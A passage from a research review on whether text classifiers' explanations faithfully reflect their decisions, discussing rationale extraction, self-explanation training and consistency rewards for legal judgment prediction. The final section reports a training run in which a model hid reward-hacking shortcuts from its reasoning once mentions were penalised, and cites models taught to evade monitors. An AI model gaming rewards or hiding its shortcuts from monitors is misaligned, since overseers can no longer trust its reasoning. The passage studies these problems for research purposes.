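Reasoning written before the answer was far more useful, but mostly because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.2. In one example, the reasoning already included the fact that the passage doesn't mention the office named in the second question, which nearly answers that question. The advantage of reasoning written first is therefore weaker evidence about faithfulness than the raw figures suggest.

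Only the small gain in the first row applies to a label-first classifier. A post-hoc method that named the most influential sentence did several times better than the model's own explanation. Hong and Roth prompted their models rather than training them to explain, so a trained classifier might do better, but the gains from reasoning before the answer are not evidence that it would.

Another experiment used the label-first order throughout. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models label film reviews and inference pairs. Each model then tried to change its own label by editing the text as little as possible, and classified the edited version. A model that can identify what its label depends on should succeed. Larger models succeeded much more often, and the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points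 with each doubling in size. A label-first model can therefore identify what its label depends on well enough to change it, at least if the model is large. The T5 and mT5 classifiers that produced most of the training results are small by comparison.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key evidence for their label before editing the text. The edits then overlapped more with the words that people had highlighted as important, but changed the label less often. Asking for evidence had made the edits more like a person's choices but less faithful to what the models' own labels depended on. Training on court views also pushes a model towards what a person would write, so it could well have the same effect.

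## Can training make the explanation track the decision?

When a classifier learns from court views, training rewards it for giving the reasons a court would give, whether or not those reasons affected its label. Researchers have tried to change this by limiting what the classifier can read, building training explanations from the model's own behaviour, and rewarding answers whose parts are consistent with each other.

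### A classifier that sees only the extract

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. A selector reads the whole text and picks out some of its words. A predictor then receives only those words and outputs the answer. In the main experiment, the texts were beer reviews and the answer was the reviewer's star rating for one aspect, such as smell.

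Nobody told the selector which words to pick. For each review, training reduced

(predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (breaks in the selection)

λ₁ keeps the extract short, and λ₂ favours whole phrases by penalising breaks, the points where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. Because each word is either selected or not, training can't adjust the selection by small amounts. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled a few selections for each review and made those with a lower training loss more probable.

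People had marked which sentences in 994 beer reviews dealt with which aspect of the beer. For ratings of appearance, the selector chose 14% of the words, and 96.3% of those came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 80.6% for an attention model that chose about as many words. For palate, the feel of the beer in the mouth, the figures were 80.2% for the selector and 65.3% for the attention model.

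This design guarantees that the predictor used only the extract, because the rest of the description never reaches it. If the extract is "took a laptop from a café table", a lawyer knows that the predictor chose "theft" without reading about the punches. But the selector read the whole description, and nothing shows why it left the punches out. A pipeline that writes its explanations also doesn't show why it left details out.

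Brinner and Zarrieß (2025) warn in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* that the selector can also turn the words into a code. Suppose the selector keeps the word "the" whenever a case looks like theft and "a" whenever it looks like robbery. The predictor learns alongside the selector, so it can learn the code. If 21 common words appear in nearly every description, they form 210 pairs, enough to give each of the 200 charges in Huang and colleagues' data its own pair. A two-word extract would then be sufficient to predict the charge, but it wouldn't explain the decision.

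The beer results make it unlikely that the selector passed on the rating in a complete code, since arbitrary code words would often have come from the wrong sentences. It is harder to rule out a milder version, in which the selector determines the rating by choosing which evidence to keep. For example, it could keep a sentence's praise for the colour and drop its complaint about the foam.

One fix adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector learns to make that prediction fail, so it has to put all the real evidence in the extract. Brinner and Zarrieß consider this only a partial solution, and the selector could presumably still add a code word to the evidence.

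In their own method, one model reads the whole text, predicts its label, and gives each word an importance score between 0 and 1 for each class. Training then makes two altered copies of the text, one with the unimportant words faded out and one with the important words faded out. The scores are good if the model still predicts the right label from the first copy but gives that label a low probability on the second. Training uses the copies only to improve the scores, not to teach the model to classify the copies, so the model has no chance to learn a code.

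Brinner and Zarrieß tested this on the film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated and on biology abstracts about invasive species. They calculated comprehensiveness and sufficiency much as *ERASER* does, but averaged them over extracts of 5% to 95% of the words. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. Shapley values, a post-hoc method, estimate each word's average effect across many partial versions of the text.

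| Method | Films: label F1 | Films: compr. | Films: suff. | Biology: label F1 | Biology: compr. | Biology: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier with Shapley values | 0.965 | 0.827 | −0.029 | 0.776 | 0.587 | −0.012 |
| Selector and predictor | 0.930 | 0.210 | −0.024 | 0.753 | 0.367 | −0.052 |
| Selector, predictor and third network | 0.955 | 0.354 | 0.003 | 0.703 | 0.472 | 0.017 |
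| Single model | 0.975 | 0.851 | −0.029 | 0.777 | 0.697 | 0.088 |

Restricting the predictor to an extract made the labels less accurate on both datasets. It also gave low comprehensiveness, probably because a selector needs only enough evidence to get the label right and can leave out the rest of a long review. The single model avoided both problems and produced its scores in one pass, whereas Shapley values need hundreds.

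The single model's high comprehensiveness is less impressive than it looks, because training rewarded nearly the same thing that the test measures. Its sufficiency on the biology abstracts was the worst of the four. It also lacks the original guarantee, because its classifier has read the whole text, so the importance scores are once again a learned report that may be wrong in a particular case.

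### Explanations built from the model's own behaviour

An extract can't cite Article 269. For explanations that a model writes itself, the difficulty is finding faithful examples to train on, since a person can't know why the model chose its label. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, got their examples by experimenting on the models. They used Tulu 2, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. For each text x with predicted label ŷ, they blanked out one word w at a time and measured how far the label's probability fell:

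influence of w = p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x without w)

Each explanation was based on the word that most influenced the model's label. In "I hate waking up early", which the model labels negative, that word is "hate". Some models learned to name the word, some to rewrite the sentence with it blanked out, and some to replace it with a word that should reverse the label, such as "love".

To test an explanation, Doi and colleagues made the edit it implied and asked for the label again in a fresh session. They counted the explanation as faithful if the label changed. The table gives the share of explanations that passed for models that named a word.

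| Model and training | Sentiment of tweets | Inference | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, no extra training | 12.0% | 19.9% | 24.8% |
| 7 billion, correct labels | 12.6% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| 7 billion, constructed explanations | 30.0% | 45.7% | 19.9% |
| 13 billion, no extra training | 14.0% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| 13 billion, correct labels | 14.1% | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| 13 billion, constructed explanations | 25.5% | 29.9% | 28.1% |

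Training on the constructed examples raised the score in 15 of 18 comparisons across all three kinds of explanation. Training on correct labels mostly didn't raise it, so practice at the task can't account for the gain.

The scores look low partly because a label often depends on several words. On the tweets, even the constructed explanations passed only 34.2% of the time for the smaller model and 30.4% for the larger one. The trained models came fairly close to those rates.

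Doi and colleagues write that label accuracy did not drop significantly, but after the models learned to name words, accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger model and from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller one. This also makes the larger model's improvement on news topics harder to interpret, because a model that is less sure of its labels may change them more often when any word is removed. Blanking out random words would show how much this matters. Accuracy rose on the tweets, so unstable labels are a less likely explanation there.

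Learning to name a word also carried over to new situations better than learning to blank out or replace words, which brought little gain on new tasks. A larger model trained on tweets improved by 7.2 percentage points on inference and 4.4 on news topics, and it named different words there, such as "Iraq" and "Stocks" instead of "hate" and "can't". When Doi and colleagues let models name as many words as they liked, the larger model scored 43.5% on tweets, compared with 23.4% without training. A model trained only to name words from tweets also became better at blanking them out and replacing them, which suggests that it learned something more general than a format.

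The study didn't test written reasons. In a written argument, each step should affect the next one as well as the label, and Doi and colleagues point out that faithful examples of this are hard to construct. Blanking out every word in turn would also be much slower for a case description of several hundred words than for a tweet.

G-TEx (graph-guided textual explanation generation) tries to turn the words that influenced a label into a written explanation by feeding highlighted input words into the component that writes it. Yuan, Sun and colleagues published the method in 2025, and it is also a chapter of Sun's *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). In the café case, the component would start from "punches" and "breaks free" if those words had driven the label, or from "the next day" if that phrase had.

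Highlighting words separately can miss important connections between them. In one of Sun's fact-checking examples, the name "Rodney" appears in both a claim and the evidence for it, and the match matters more than either occurrence alone. Some highlighting methods therefore score pairs of words or longer passages.

Guiding the writer in this way should make the text more faithful, but doesn't guarantee it. The highlights are estimates, and a fluent writer can add reasons that the highlights don't support. For example, a court view for robbery nearly always mentions the defendant's purpose, so a model may include one even if the purpose had no effect on the label.

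### Rewarding consistency

Juris Policy Optimization, which Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, developed for Chinese criminal cases, first teaches a model to reason in a fixed order and then rewards it for accurate and consistent answers. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Fact extraction sets out who did what, when and where, and with what result.
2. Statutory analysis identifies the relevant articles and matches their elements to the facts.
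3. Charge determination names the crime.
4. Sentence prediction starts from the legal range, chooses a starting point within it and adjusts for circumstances such as surrender.

The model then repeats the articles, charge and sentence in a separate answer block. Published judgments don't contain reasoning in this form, so a larger model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, wrote it. This teacher model was given both the facts and the correct judgment, and explained how to get from the facts to the judgment. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 239,515 of these texts. Because the reasoning comes before the answer, a mistake in an early step can lead to a wrong label.

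In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote several answers to each of 9,691 cases, and training made the answers with higher rewards more probable. The reward was

R = 0.75 R_legal + 0.0625 R_structure + 0.1875 R_consistency

R_legal compares the answer block with the real judgment and checks its format. For articles and charges, it multiplies precision by recall. For sentences, it is exp(−3 × relative error), so an answer of 10 months instead of 12 scores 0.61. R_structure gives credit for each of the four steps that is present and long enough. R_consistency is the average of three scores:

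- For the facts and the articles, a simple model based on word counts estimates how probable each cited article is.
- For the articles and the charge, a table lists which articles govern which charges.
- For the charge and the sentence, the score is highest at the most typical sentence for that charge and falls away on either side.

Training also gives more weight to tokens the model was unsure about and to steps with high consistency scores. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 20,396 test cases.

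| Training | Articles | Charge | Sentence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.451 | 0.382 | 0.114 | 0.198 |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's texts | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.391 | 0.622 |
| The same, then a reward for correct answers only | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.454 | 0.678 |
| Full method without the consistency reward | 0.918 | 0.908 | 0.481 | 0.682 |
| Full method | 0.929 | 0.921 | 0.536 | 0.791 |

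The consistency reward improved the consistency score most, by 0.109, as expected, because the score averages the same three quantities as the reward. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat the other scores as their main evidence. The reward raised those scores by only 0.011 for articles and 0.013 for charges, but by 0.055 for sentences, from 0.481 to 0.536. For a single prediction, that increase would mean an error of 21% instead of 24%.

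That gain may not come from better reasoning. The charge-and-sentence score is highest for typical sentences, so it pulls predictions towards the usual sentence for each charge, which can reduce the average error. When Kang and colleagues removed only this score, the sentence result fell from 0.536 to 0.497, most of the way to the result without any consistency reward.

R_consistency also leaves out the written reasons. It uses only the facts and the predicted articles, charge and sentence, so two outputs with the same answers for a case get the same consistency score, however different their reasoning. In one sample case, a man had pushed a neighbour in a dispute over drainage pipes and broken the neighbour's leg. The model justified a 10-month sentence by citing the man's voluntary surrender, but the facts printed with the case mention no surrender. Unless the printed facts are incomplete,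 the model invented it. The output still got full marks for the article and charge and 0.61 for the sentence, and nothing in the reward penalises an invented surrender.

The reward can even discourage a correct citation. The word-count model's probabilities sum to 1 across all articles, so two cited articles can't average more than 0.5. An answer to the café case that correctly cites both Article 263 and Article 269 could therefore score lower on this part of the reward than an answer that cites only one. R_legal has the opposite effect, but a missing secondary article was still the most common type of error, at 27.5%.

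Legal experts rated the reasoning higher after the full training method than after fine-tuning. Three experts marked each step in 800 cases as satisfactory or not, without knowing which version of a 7-billion-parameter model had written it. The share of satisfactory steps rose from 59% to 77% for charges and from 47% to 70% for sentencing. The ratings correlated with the automatic consistency scores at 0.64 to 0.72, presumably because good reasons and right answers tend to occur together. The ratings are evidence that the reasons are sound, but not that the reasons determined the label.

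It is also unclear whether writing the four steps made the labels more accurate. Kang and colleagues say four-step supervision is useful because the model's score on charges rose from 0.382 to 0.847 after fine-tuning. But fine-tuning also showed the model 239,515 correct judgments, and neither the main results nor the appendices include a model trained on the labels alone.

Kang and colleagues report a lead of about seven points over the best earlier system on another dataset, but that lead is doubtful. The article and charge scores in the table average the F1 of each case, so rare charges count for little, unlike in the usual macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight. Kang and colleagues write that they switched to averaging over labels for the comparison with earlier work, but the figures they give match their case-by-case scores to the third decimal, which would be very unlikely if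 they had switched.

### Editing one decisive fact

In the paper's most relevant experiment, collaborators with legal training edited one decisive fact in each of 500 test cases, such as the grade of an injury or the quantity of drugs. They then checked whether the model's article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, including a version whose teacher could give the answer first and then justify it.

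| Training | Teacher's reasoning | Sentence score | Changed as the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.211 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning | From facts to answer | 0.422 | 0.61 |
| Full method | From facts to answer | 0.551 | 0.83 |
| Full method | From answer to reasons | 0.522 | 0.60 |

With 500 cases, chance could move these rates by about four percentage points, so it doesn't explain the rise from 0.61 to 0.83. The last row suggests that the rise didn't come simply from a more accurate model handling edited cases better. The answer-first version predicted sentences much better than the model that had only been fine-tuned, but it was no more sensitive to the decisive facts.

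The last row also shows that the reward wasn't enough by itself. Both versions of the full method used the same reward and the same correct answers, and both teachers knew the judgment. Only the teacher's written reasoning differed, and this made as large a difference as the whole reinforcement learning stage. When the teacher reasoned backwards from the answer, the model apparently learned to do the same and to rely less on the facts. This is good evidence that the text used in training can change what the labels depend on.

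Kang and colleagues go further and conclude that the written reasoning drives the prediction. Their test can't show that, because it changes the facts and checks only the answers. A classifier that writes no reasons could pass by predicting a longer prison sentence when the quantity of drugs goes up, just as such a classifier could pass the authority swaps of Sadhu and colleagues.

Testing the written steps requires editing the reasoning itself, as Lanham and colleagues did. One could, for example, change the grade of injury in the facts the model extracted. Kang and colleagues report no such experiment. They also don't give the fact-editing result for a model trained without the consistency reward, so it is unknown whether that reward contributed to the 0.83.

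### Rewarding the text or the dependence

Suppose a trainer gives the café model a point whenever its explanation for a robbery mentions violence and Article 269. The model can earn every point by writing the same sentence after each robbery label, even if the label still depends on the arrest "the next day". The reward improves the explanation's wording without changing how the model chooses the label.

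Suppose the model gets the café case twice, with the punches and then without them, and earns the point only if it answers "robbery" the first time and "theft" the second. The explanation's wording can't earn this point, because the label has to depend on the punches. But the explanation could still be wrong about why the label changed, so a reward for faithfulness would also have to check that removing the fact it names changes the label. This is close to what Doi and colleagues taught their models.

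Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an accidental test of what a reward on the text can do. In one small training run, which wasn't part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting a high score without doing the task as intended.

During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

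In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, although the evidence comes from only two runs. If a trainer penalised a legal classifier's explanations for citing the date of arrest as a reason to classify a case as robbery, the classifier could likewise stop mentioning the date and go on using it.

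Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model's reasoning for how much information it carries about the model's output. The method needs neither correct labels nor a second model to judge the text. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, for example because earlier training had shortened it or taught the model to evade a monitor. The reasoning became more useful to monitors in all three. In models without such damage, the method made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

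For a classifier, this kind of reward would need a safeguard against label leakage, because an explanation that just states the label could receive most of the reward.

More capable models may also depend less on what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before further training are also better at reasoning without written steps. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models, both of which Juris Policy Optimization uses, can also increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI studied general-purpose models and calls its two measures imperfect, but the finding suggests that researchers should retest whether the written steps matter whenever they move to a stronger base model.
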